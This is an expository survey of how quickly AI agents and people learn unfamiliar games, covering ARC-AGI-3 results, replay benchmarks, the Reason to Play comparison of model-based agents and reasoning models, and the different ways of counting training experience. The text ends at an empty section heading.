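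In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a pointer. The player is not told how to win, whereas AdA always received its goal in coded form. Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The designers required every later level to remain unsolved after a million steps of random play in their tests. Random play finds the first key in Montezuma's Revenge about once in half a million steps, so these levels are hard exploration problems by the same standard.

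The score measures action efficiency. If a typical person needed *h* actions for a level and the agent used *a*, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so the levels in a five-level game count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. An agent that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. Reasoning and calculation between moves do not count as actions.

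The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. The foundation gave each game to about ten people and kept it only if at least two finished it, so its statement that people can solve every game does not mean that most people solve most games. According to the play counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The scoring formula defines the typical person as the median player among those who completed the level. An earlier version used the second-best player, which let one lucky run set the standard.

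At the launch in March 2026, the leading language models could hardly play. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. A small network had won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three private games. It learned which actions changed the screen and used this to guide its trial and error, without working out the rules.

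### GPT-6 Astra passes the human baseline

Six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores in two set-ups on the 55 private games used for commercial models. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

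| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With context management at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games.

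Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it devised, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of how the patrols moved, and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Astra built these tools during play, whereas EMPA's designers had supplied comparable ones in the form of a language for rules and a planner that searched with them.

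Later systems have also scored well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with context management. Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source program that can run offline. The two scores are not directly comparable, because entrants could build their programs specially for the competition.

### Objections to the ARC-AGI-3 result

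Astra's dependence on the set-up is the easiest objection to check. At high effort, context management raised the score by 45 percentage points with the same weights and games. Longer thinking doesn't explain the gain, since Astra scored 96.7% with context management even at the lowest effort setting, well above its best standard result. We would expect this if Astra adapts in context. If everything the agent has learned about a game is in its record of recent events, it will learn poorly when that record is poor, as AdA's memory experiments also showed. The organisers still think that a future system with general human-level ability should succeed in the standard set-up, and they now report both scores.

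Context management of this kind applies to any long conversation, whereas some set-ups contain strategies for particular games. In the foundation's early tests, a set-up designed around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation excludes such systems from its official results because their designers have supplied part of the solution.

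A second objection is that in these games the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing moves until the player does. Atari games demand quick reactions, and sticky actions also make exact plans unreliable. ARC Prize accepts the objection, saying that the benchmark is tightly bounded in scope and format, has deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world. It calls Astra's result a step towards generalization but not proof of artificial general intelligence. The restriction does help in measuring sample efficiency, because slow reactions don't hold back a player that learns quickly.

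The most serious objection is that Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played the games. In the formula T/N + a, its few actions per level correspond to a, and the score leaves out T. The training could also have included games like these. The foundation had warned in April that a company can generate millions of imitation puzzles and train on them, which removes most of the need to adapt. It suspected this had happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not, because Google's Gemini 3 had used their colour code without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, it therefore kept most of the games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. This is better protection against memorised solutions than against practice on similar games.

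The view that fast adaptation is learned predicts heavy training, so the need for it does not count against the view. The result shows that a trained system can work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical successful player takes. It does not show how much of that ability came from text, from practice at solving problems, or from other games.

### Learning over repeated episodes

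In ARC-AGI-3, the player plays each game once. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve when they can replay a game. It has 20 text games with hidden rules that are new or run against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. Players get five episodes per game, or ten in the five hardest games, and the agents' weights stay fixed. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game.

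The table gives each score as a percentage of a reference score for that game, usually the best possible score. Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that pass the game to the model and manage its tools and records.

| Player | Best episode | Average episode | Gain from early to late episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
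| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues stress that the best people reached higher peak scores than any agent. But the first row uses the top scorer among more than 20 people in each game, while each agent's figure is an average over three attempts. Compared with the average student, the leading agents scored nearly twice as much and gained more than twice as much from experience.

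Li and colleagues also tested whether adaptation in context depended on the history of earlier episodes. With the full history, Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points from early to late episodes, but when the researchers erased its record after each episode, its scores fell by 5.1. Another model, Kimi K3, gained 16.9 points with the history and 0.3 without it. Because the models' weights were fixed, only the history could have carried lessons from one episode to the next.

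Some of those lessons were too specific. In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same. Over ten episodes in OpenCode, Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per episode when the same version repeated and by 3.5 when the version changed. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 4.9 and 2.2. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which menu item had worked but not why, and chose the same position after the menu had changed.

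The agents were also less likely than people to keep exploring. The study compared the three best students in each game with several agents based on Opus 5, in games that stayed the same between episodes. The students varied their actions more from one episode to the next. After a drop in score, students set a personal record in the next episode a third of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 failed several times with the more valuable stones, concluded that it should never combine them, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791.

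## Rival explanations tested on the same games

EfficientZero learns a model of each Atari game from the screen, while EMPA starts with a language for describing objects and rules. Both learn quickly, but their developers tested them on different games, so the results do not show which approach comes closer to people. In May 2026, *Reason to Play* compared the two approaches on games that 32 people had also learned. It also tested DDQN and eight large reasoning models, which are language models trained further, usually on problems with checkable answers, to write out their reasoning before they answer.

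### What each explanation predicts

EMPA and EfficientZero V2 both plan with a model of the game, but their models differ. Ahmed and colleagues describe agents like EMPA as explicitly representing objects and the rules for their collisions. EfficientZero V2, by Wang and colleagues, has to learn from scratch how one game state leads to the next. If agents mainly lack a model to plan with, EfficientZero V2 should come close to human performance. If they mainly lack the knowledge people start with, EMPA and the reasoning models should come close, but EfficientZero V2 should not.

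The table lists the predictions for a game the agent has never played. "Fast" means in about as many actions as a person needs.

| What agents lack | DDQN | EfficientZero V2 | EMPA | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good way to explore | Slow | Slow | Fast, because it plans what to touch | Fast if they test things systematically |
| A learned model | Slow | Fast | Fast | Unclear |
| Prior knowledge | Slow | Slow | Fast | Fast |
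| Practice at adapting | Slow | Slow | Unclear, because its designers supplied its way of learning | Fast |

Only the learned-model explanation predicts that EfficientZero V2 will learn quickly, so it is the only explanation that these agents' results could count against. The missing-knowledge and missing-practice explanations make the same prediction wherever both make a clear one.

### How the study worked

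The human data came from an earlier brain-imaging experiment. Each person played six games of nine levels, spending 60 seconds on a level and restarting it after every win or loss. Objects appeared as coloured squares, and the instructions said that the colours gave no clue to the rules. The paper counts 12 games because it treats two groups of players separately, but only seven are distinct. Both groups played the same five games, and the sixth was Plaque Attack for the group of 11 and Avoid George for the group of 21.

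The games differ in what the player has to do. In Chase, the player catches fleeing birds, which become carcasses. If another fleeing bird touches a carcass, the carcass turns into a predator, so the order of catches matters. In Lemmings, the player digs tunnels to guide creatures that walk by themselves. Later levels add rules. In Bait, for example, the player eventually has to make the key by pushing metal into a mould.

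The reasoning models received each screen as text listing the score, anything the character was carrying, and the colour and position of each object. They had to work out which object they controlled. Their weights stayed fixed, but the conversation recorded everything they had seen, done and thought.

DDQN and EfficientZero V2 received the grid with a separate layer for each kind of object, so they did not have to learn to tell colours apart. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each game. They also corrected seven programming errors in an earlier version of DDQN, one of which had limited its random exploration to two of the six actions. These corrections make DDQN a fairer baseline.

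Agents had to win a level twice in a row before moving on. For most comparisons, the researchers applied the same rule to the human records by discarding all play after a person failed to meet it.

### Measuring the distance from people

The main measure compares how many steps people and agents took to win a level for the first time. It is an earth mover's distance, the least average amount by which one set of values must shift to match another. For two lists of equal length, each sorted from shortest to longest, it is

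distance = average of |ln(agent's steps) − ln(people's steps)|

The logarithm makes the measure depend on the ratio of the agent's steps to people's. If people took 40, 80 and 160 steps to win three levels and an agent took 400, 800 and 1,600, every ratio would be 10 and the distance would be ln 10, or 2.3. An agent that took half as many steps as people would have the same distance, 0.69, as one that took twice as many. The measure therefore shows how closely an agent's learning times resemble people's, not how efficiently the agent learns.

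| Player | Distance from people | Levels solved | Median steps to first win | Median steps for each later win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 73 | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 61 to 121 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 312 | 34 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | Not given | 173 | 40 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 4,657 | 189 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro had the smallest distance, 0.28. The paper's figures for later wins suggest that it uses natural logarithms. If so, the typical difference is a factor of about 1.3, compared with 22 for DDQN and 25 for EfficientZero V2.

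The distance covers only levels that an agent won, so an agent can look human by winning a few easy ones. The smallest reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 12 of 108 levels but had a smaller distance than EMPA, so the distance is informative only alongside the solve rate.

### Two tallies of levels solved

The solve rates in the table count every level of every game, including levels an agent never reached. DeepSeek V3.2 did best among the reasoning models, with 65%. These rates may understate how well agents do relative to people. An agent stuck on the fourth level lost credit for all the later ones, but the human figure appears to come from the original sessions, where people moved on after 60 seconds even if they had failed.

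A second tally in the paper averages the rates for the seven games and appears to leave out levels an agent never reached. In this tally, DeepSeek V3.2 scores 87%, EfficientZero V2 80%, people 76%, EMPA 54% and DDQN 47%. So whether the best reasoning model solved more levels than people depends on the tally.

The median steps to a first win come from the second tally, where EMPA's median is more than four times the human one. That is hard to reconcile with a distance of 0.49, which means a typical difference of about 1.6 times. In the second tally, EMPA also solved just 6% of levels in Bait, a game it finished in the tests by Tsividis and colleagues. The levels were not the same, but the discrepancy makes it unsafe to rank EMPA against the other agents on these figures. Under either tally, the clearest results are that the stronger reasoning models solved many levels in about as many steps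 as people and that DDQN needed far more.

### The warm-up behind EfficientZero's score

Before the first level, EfficientZero V2 trained on three easier levels that the researchers had designed for each game. Its distance of 3.22 includes the steps from that training as part of learning the game, but the median of 173 appears to leave them out.

Without the warm-up, EfficientZero V2 took a median of 31 steps to win a level of Lemmings, compared with 46 for people. On Zelda it took a median of 386 steps, compared with 62 for people, and a quarter of its wins took more than 24,000 steps. So once it had learned how a game worked, it could often, but not reliably, win a new level about as quickly as a person.

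If the question is how much play an agent needs to learn an unfamiliar game, the total should include the warm-up. By that measure, the main prediction of the learned-model explanation fails, because learning the model takes far more play than people need. The results do support a narrower claim, that a learned model helps an agent handle new levels of a game it has already practised. Ye and colleagues had shown that such a model can also greatly reduce the play needed to learn Atari games from scratch, though their agent still needed two hours.

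### Repeating a winning route

After winning a level once, people needed a median of 32 steps for each later win. EMPA and EfficientZero V2 came close. The reasoning models took 45 to 88 steps, although they got their first wins about as quickly as people did.

One cause, seen in the models' written reasoning, is that some repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then to the key and back to the door might do so again instead of going straight to the key. The smaller models also failed to react to characters' new positions on levels where the characters moved differently each time.

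This repetition was rarer in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. Even the quickest reasoning model took 45 steps, so repetition cannot explain the whole gap. EMPA and EfficientZero V2 use a model of the game to search for a route, which may be why they take fewer steps once they have learned the rules.

Other studies also suggest that learning the rules and learning to play well are partly separate. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language agents as they repeatedly played games in which short-sighted moves appeal to beginners. In Othello, for instance, a beginner may flip as many discs as possible, although this can leave fewer good moves later. People shifted fairly steadily towards better long-term choices, while the agents' gains were noisy and often temporary.

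The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full rules of a card game, Earthborne Rangers, and let them take notes. The models improved almost not at all over as many as 30 plays. Newer models did improve in experiments by Li and colleagues, but in one of those games an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests and still failed to save a room for a guest who arrived later.

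### How much the hints helped

In the main runs, the prompt described how grid games generally work and suggested ways to discover the rules, but did not give the rules of the specific game. The researchers also wrote a minimal prompt, which listed only the available actions and the reply format, and another that gave the full rules.

The paper reports no solve rates for the minimal prompt, but it describes one run in which DeepSeek V3.2 played Zelda. The model began with more than 12,000 characters of reasoning, much of it about which object it controlled. It moved up, saw the dark blue square move, and concluded that this was its character. It went to the nearest object first, and won after 33 steps by carrying an orange object to a green one. Later it touched a gold object and died. It had considered that the gold object might be treasure, but after dying it suspected the object was an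 enemy.

The Zelda run shows that the model could learn a game without the general hints, but Zelda was the game people solved most often. One run is not enough to determine how much the hints contributed to the other results. GPT-6 Astra's near-complete score on ARC-AGI-3, where players receive no instructions, is better evidence that a strong model can succeed without hints.

### Knowledge alone is not enough

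The researchers also stopped the models from reasoning before each move and removed earlier reasoning from the record they could consult. DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate fell from 65% to 18%, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 55% to 19%. The models kept everything they had learned in training, so stored knowledge alone did not produce their original results. Because the test made both changes at once, it does not show which mattered more.

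The language model that did so badly in the experiments by Colas and colleagues was LLaMA-3.1-70B, an older model with a scratch pad and instructions to reason step by step. But an agent with a planner and the true rules solved most of the games in its first life. Language models have since become larger and been trained to reason, so comparing the two studies does not separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning training.

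Knowing the rules does not help much if a model cannot plan a route. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) described the rules of three small maze games to models with up to 8 billion weights. The models won about 33%, 24% and 17% of the time. Turning on reasoning raised the win rate by about 36 percentage points on average. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they had great difficulty even stating their own position.

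### The distance to Montezuma's Revenge

These experiments require much shorter searches than Montezuma's Revenge, where random play needs about half a million steps to find the first key. People typically won a level within about 70 steps, and some levels took a single key press. Neither DDQN nor EfficientZero V2 had a novelty bonus or an archive of places to return to, so the study provides little evidence on whether better exploration or curiosity would have helped them.

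The text games also separate deciding what to do from doing it, because each move is a word and nothing depends on timing. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o recognised from the screen that it should fetch the key in Montezuma's Revenge, but it could not carry out the moves and scored zero. A player can therefore have the right goal and still fail because of difficulties with control that the text games remove. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its score does not show what current models can do.

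*PoE-World* uses prior knowledge to learn a model quickly, so it fits partly under both the knowledge and the learned-model explanations. A language model writes many small programs, each predicting part of what happens in a game, and the system gives more weight to those that fit its observations. It can build a usable model of Montezuma's Revenge from just a few observations.

### What the brain scans can add

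The researchers also tested how well activity inside each model predicted activity in the players' brains. The reasoning models predicted it about ten times as well as DDQN and EfficientZero V2. In visual areas, the correlation was 0.07 to 0.10 for the best reasoning models and below 0.015 for the other agents.

This result does little to explain how people learn games so fast. The models processed recorded human play without choosing moves, and neither shortening their record of recent events nor changing the hints made much difference to how well they matched the brain data. The researchers conclude that the match reflects how a model represents the current situation, not how it learns or plans. The model that best matched the brain data also did not have the most humanlike learning times.

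### Separating knowledge from practice

*Reason to Play* weakens the claim that a learned model is enough for an agent to match people on a new game. It cannot separate the benefit of knowledge from the benefit of practice at adapting, because the reasoning models' training supplied both. It also cannot isolate the effect of exploration, because EMPA and the reasoning models had knowledge that helped them decide what to try.

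A better test would start with two copies of the same language model. One would practise on thousands of varied games with hidden rules. The other would use the same amount of computation to read descriptions of those games and their rules, without playing them. Both would then play pairs of new games that differed only in whether the rules matched what they had learned. For example, a pushed block would move away from the player in one game and towards the player in the other.

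| Main cause of fast learning | Familiar rules | Rules that contradict expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Both copies fast | Both copies slow |
| Practice at adapting | Only the practised copy fast | Only the practised copy fast |

If both causes mattered, the practised copy would lead in both games, but both copies would learn more slowly when the rules contradicted expectations. *SciGame* (2026) tests models on altered scientific laws. In its adaptive setting, the top model succeeded in 16.7% of episodes with one set of altered laws and 1.7% with another set based on historical laws. *SciGame* suggests that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered relations. But it did not compare copies of one model with different training, so it tests only half of this design.

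*Reason to Play* proposes two further controls: pairs of games that differ in a single mental demand, and games that display all their rules from the start, which would leave only planning and execution to test. To isolate exploration, the researchers could give both copies a recording of the same informative moves before they played. If the practised copy's lead then disappeared, its advantage would lie in choosing what to try. The first reward would have to be far enough away that random play almost never reached it, or the test would again leave out the problem that makes Montezuma's Revenge hard.

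## What is counted when agents are compared with people

Go-Explore, Agent57 and MuZero played each game for years or decades, while the human tester whose scores serve as the reference practised for two hours. The size of this gap depends on the person chosen for comparison, the unit of measurement, and how much earlier experience is counted.

### The systems side by side

| Player | Frames | Continuous play | Fewest possible episodes | Resets | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
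|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, shrunken screen | 30 billion | 15.8 years | 75,000 | Yes | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 50,000 | Yes | 1,731,645 |
| Policy-based Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 12 billion | 6.3 years | 30,000 | No | 97,728 |
| Agent57 | 78 billion | 41 years | 722,000 | No | 9,352 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 185,000 | No | 0 |
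| MEME | 390 million | 75 days | 3,600 | No | Above 4,753 |
| Human tester | 432,000 | 2 hours | 4 | No | 4,753 |

The episode counts are calculated as if every game ran to its time limit, which is 400,000 frames for Go-Explore and the usual 108,000 for the others. These counts mean little for the versions with resets. For example, Go-Explore with the shrunken screen explored in rounds of at most 400 frames, so it loaded a saved state at least 50 million times across its ten exploration runs.

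The frame counts also measure different things. MuZero and Go-Explore trained for a fixed number of frames. The figures for Agent57 and MEME are the number of frames each needed to pass the human reference on its slowest game, which for Agent57 was Skiing. Agent57 passed the human reference on Montezuma's Revenge earlier, but still needed more than 5 billion frames. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report the highest average score from any point in training, so the 9,352 points are not tied to a particular frame count. Fan counts 100 billion frames for Agent57, or 52.7 years, and observes that nobody can have practised an Atari game for that long because the games are not that old.

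### How quickly people learn

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recorded how people improve in their first minutes of play. Its 127 participants, recruited online, each played an unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, knowing only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. People outscored a fully trained DDQN in two of the four games, Frostbite and Venture, but scored lower than it in Amidar and Stargunner.

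People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the scores DDQN reached after 46 and 115 hours of play on all four games. On Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. In every game except Amidar, they reached the level of DeepMind's tester within 15 minutes.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the human curves show each player's best score so far, whereas the tester's figure is an average over about 20 games. A player therefore needed only one game as good as the tester's average to reach the tester's level. On Frostbite, Lake or one of his colleagues scored 4,060 after about five minutes of play and 4,920 after 10 to 15 minutes, compared with the tester's average of 4,335.

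Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with DDQN's first 115 hours unfair, because people start with a working visual system and the agent has to learn to see. So they also compared how fast people and DDQN improved from the same score. They could not do this for Venture, where people immediately exceeded DDQN's scores between 10 and 40 million frames.

*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write small browser games that both people and agents can play. Twenty people each played eight games for 100 seconds per game, and were told only how the controls worked. The researchers then trained agents with PPO and IMPALA on the same games and noted when the agents' scores reached the human average.

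PPO reached human-level performance on Flappy Bird, a game about flying through gaps, after 1 million steps. IMPALA reached it on CoinRun, a platform game, after 81 million. Neither reached it on CaveFlyer or on VVVVVV, a game in which the player moves by reversing gravity. Each step is one frame. If the browser drew 60 frames a second, people saw about 6,000 frames per game, so the agents needed roughly 170 times as many frames on Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as many on CoinRun.

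These ratios use the better algorithm's result for each game. Only PPO learned Flappy Bird and only IMPALA matched people on CoinRun, so neither algorithm alone matched people on more than five of the eight games. Truong and colleagues used the same settings throughout and did not tune them for any game. PPO (2017) and IMPALA (2018) were also not designed to learn from little play, so the study measures standard methods rather than the best available in 2026.

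### The tester and the record holder

On Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scores 197% of the human tester's score and 0.8% of the human world record of 1.2 million points. Go-Explore without domain knowledge reaches 921% of the tester's score and 3.6% of the record. Only Go-Explore with domain knowledge scores higher than both the tester and the record.

Fan proposes replacing the tester's score with the record in the human-normalised formula. This lowers Agent57's average score over the 57 games from 4,766% to 126%. A few very high results raise even this average, so it does not mean that Agent57 beats the record on a typical game.

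Neither the world record nor the tester's score is a neutral standard. A world record is one person's best game, while the agents' scores are averages over many games. The tester's scores are also averages, but probably from shorter games. Lake and colleagues say the tester's Frostbite sessions lasted up to five minutes, although Tsividis and colleagues say the games lasted over five minutes. MuZero's test games could last 30 minutes and Go-Explore's nearly two hours. The time limit matters a great deal for a player that rarely dies. The Go-Explore agent often passed 40 million points, but it did so after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of continuous play.

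Comparing agents with the record holder instead of the tester makes most agents' scores look worse, but it also makes the agents look less slow, because record holders practise far more. The tester in *Human-level* practised for two hours, whereas people need a few months to a few years to set an Atari record, according to *GDI* (2021). A record holder who practised two hours a day for three years would have played for 2,190 hours, or 473 million frames. The 20 billion frames Go-Explore used with domain knowledge are about 42 times that amount and 46,000 times the tester's practice.

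Some researchers combine score and amount of training in one number. *GDI* divides an agent's human-normalised score by its training frames. By this measure, MuZero Reanalyze is about 36 times as efficient as the main version of MuZero, because it reached about a third of the median score with 1% of the frames. The measure favours agents that stop training early, because most agents improve fastest at the start.

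*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) fixes the score instead and defines efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (here, frames) an agent needs to reach that score. This makes ratios easier to interpret, because an agent that needs twice the frames to reach the same score learns half as efficiently, while an agent with twice the score may not play twice as well. By this definition, the 46,000-fold figure overstates the gap between MuZero and the tester on most games, because MuZero's 20 billion frames cover its whole training run, and it must have passed the tester on many games long before the end.

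### Five units for one comparison

The next table compares, in five units, MuZero's full training on one game with the tester's two hours. It applies to the 51 games on which MuZero beat the tester. No ratio is possible for Montezuma's Revenge because MuZero never scored.

| Unit | MuZero | Tester | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen actions | 5 billion | 14,400 | 350,000 |
| Frames | 20 billion | 432,000 | 46,000 |
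| Energy | 96 kWh | 0.04 kWh | 2,400 |
| Money | $500 | $32 | 16 |
| Hours on the clock | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The frames and hours are reported figures, while the other rows are rough estimates. The tester's actions are estimated at two key presses a second. MuZero used 40 chips per game, and energy use is estimated at 200 watts for each chip and 20 watts for a human brain. The agent's cost is based on a 2019 rate that Dorner quotes, $25 per billion frames in a simulated 3D world, although MuZero's planning would probably cost more. The tester's cost is based on the most that Tsividis and colleagues paid their players, $4 for 15 minutes.

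Frames are the best of these units for measuring sample efficiency, because faster chips or cheaper electricity do not change how many an agent needs, but they are a poor guide to what a laboratory pays. Counting actions instead of frames raises the ratio of agent to human experience, because an agent chooses an action 15 times a second even when nothing needs doing, while a person who leaves the joystick alone takes none.

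### Experience before the first frame

All these figures start the count when the player first sees the game. A practical argument for this is that a learner's earlier education is already complete and will serve many other tasks, so anyone who needs the learner for a new task has to provide only the experience that follows. Play in the new task is also the only experience that researchers can measure exactly. Counted this way, people learned the PlayTrain games from about 6,000 frames each, and the successful agents needed at least 170 times as many on Flappy Bird and up to 13,500 times as many on CoinRun.

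The argument for counting all prior experience is that MuZero has to learn from the game's frames what an adult learned in infancy: that the screen contains objects, that objects persist and that some of them move together. Comparing the adult's two hours with the whole of MuZero's training leaves out the adult's earlier learning but includes MuZero's. Counting everything also prevents engineers from making almost any agent appear to learn quickly by moving its training to before the count begins.

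The players in the PlayTrain study were 32.4 years old on average. Assuming 16 waking hours a day, a player of that age has been awake for roughly 189,000 hours, or 21.6 years without a break. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 billion frames, twice as many as MuZero used on a game and about half as many as Agent57 needed for Skiing.

| What counts | Person | MuZero | MuZero's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
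| Practice on one game | 432,000 frames | 20 billion | 46,000 |
| Waking life and practice on one game | 41 billion | 20 billion | 0.5 |
| Waking life and practice on 57 games | 41 billion | 1.14 trillion | 28 |

The last row shows why training agents from scratch on each game takes so much experience. The person's 41 billion frames apply to every game, and playing each of the 57 games for two hours adds only 25 million more. MuZero repeats its full training 57 times, once for each game. AdA trains across many tasks, so its experience, like a person's, is shared among them.

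The estimate depends heavily on which experience counts as relevant. If a person learns something useful for Atari in only one waking hour in a hundred, the total falls to about 410 million frames, close to the 390 million that MEME needed. A frame of ordinary life is also not equivalent to a frame of a game. Most of what a person sees in a day resembles what they saw the day before, but they also experience language, other people and the use of their hands, which they couldn't learn from any Atari game.

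The difference between the two counts is even larger for a language model. If a model is trained on 10 trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take about 114,000 years to read the same text. The model may then solve an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a person, as GPT-6 Astra did on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. It is more efficient than people if only actions in the game are counted, but far less efficient if its training is counted too.

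Evolution is harder to include. In their paper on EMPA, Tsividis and colleagues attribute the assumptions people bring to a game to evolution, development and culture. Nobody can express the evolutionary part in frames, because people inherit genes from their ancestors, not a record of what those ancestors saw. The counterpart for agents is the work of researchers, who select a published design from many experiments. The usual frame count leaves out the others. For exploration with domain knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues averaged their results over 100 runs of a billion frames each, and they averaged their policies for Montezuma's Revenge over ten training runs of 10 billion frames each. Those experiments used about 200 billion frames, although a single policy accounts for only 20 billion.

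People can learn about a game from others minutes before they play it. In the 2017 study of Atari players, people who had read Frostbite's original manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, compared with 356 for those who had not. People who had watched another player for 86 seconds averaged 1,144. Ordinary players took about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points. Because the manual contains no frames, a frame count would make its readers look like faster learners when they had received more information.

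In the same study, blurring the birds, fish, crabs and clams made no significant difference to players' first scores, which averaged 417. Tsividis and colleagues concluded that knowing about particular things, such as birds or keys, contributes little, and that more general expectations about objects matter most. However, the water, ice floes and igloo stayed recognisable, and Dubey's players took more than twice as long when every object in their game became a plain block.

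A comparison can reasonably count only play in the new game or include earlier learning too, as long as it counts the same way for people and agents. If earlier learning is included, an adult should be compared with an agent that has already trained on other tasks, and an untrained network with a newborn. The popular contrast between billions of frames and a few minutes sets an untrained network against an adult. It accurately describes how much play each needs in the new game, but it cannot show that the human brain has a better learning rule, because people have already done most of their learning elsewhere.

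### Whether cheap simulation makes the cost irrelevant

If simulated play takes little time, an engineer may not care how much of it an agent needs. MuZero got through 10.6 years of play in 12 hours, about 7,700 times as fast as a person could. Dorner reports that DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames in 2015, so MuZero processed frames 1,900 times as fast less than five years later.

By 2026, a single computer with four graphics processors could reach similar speeds on simple games. Truong and colleagues trained IMPALA on their games at more than a million steps a second with a small network, and at about 350,000 with the larger network they used in the comparison with people. With the larger network, the 81 million steps on CoinRun take about four minutes. PPO ran at about 68,000 steps a second, so it would have matched people on Flappy Bird in about 15 seconds, less than the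 100 seconds the people spent playing. The language model's work on each of six new games or variants cost between 5 and 36 cents.

This is a strong argument for a game that already runs on a computer. An agent that needs 13,500 times as much play as a person, but finishes in four minutes, has no practical disadvantage. The argument holds only if the simulator is fast, it matches the task, and more play eventually produces a solution.

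Training slows as the simulated world becomes more detailed. PlayTrain's training speed fell from about 350,000 steps a second to 39,000 on a larger version of the game Q*bert, which draws about 4,000 shapes per frame. A simulator that models liquids, cloth or other people would be even slower.

More play also helps little when an agent has no good way to explore. On the two-action chain, a thousand times as much play lets a random agent solve a chain only ten steps longer. At a million steps a second, a random agent would solve a 40-step chain in under a month, but a 60-step chain would take about 70,000 years. MuZero scored no points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 hours of very fast play.

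The mismatch between simulator and task is clearest for physical machines. Ecoffet and colleagues' simulated robot arm moved at a realistic speed, so the training time on a real arm can be estimated. After the 19 days of exploration, learning a reliable policy would take up to five years. A hundred arms working in parallel could finish that learning in under three weeks if none broke.

Resets would also be a problem. The program explored for 30 actions, or 2.4 seconds, and then loaded another saved state. One exploration run therefore needed at least 667,000 resets. If a technician took 30 seconds to put the arm and the object back each time, the resets alone would take 231 days of continuous work. The technician could not restore many of the saved states by hand, such as those in which the object was falling.

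Dorner gives similar reasons for measuring sample efficiency. Machines that act in the real world are often fragile, slow or expensive, and many real processes are too hard to simulate. Engineers commonly avoid most of the physical practice by training a robot's policy in simulation and then transferring it to the machine, but the simulator's accuracy then limits the result. Progress on games helps with real tasks only if agents need fewer samples, or if simulators and transfer improve.

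### How fast the cost has fallen

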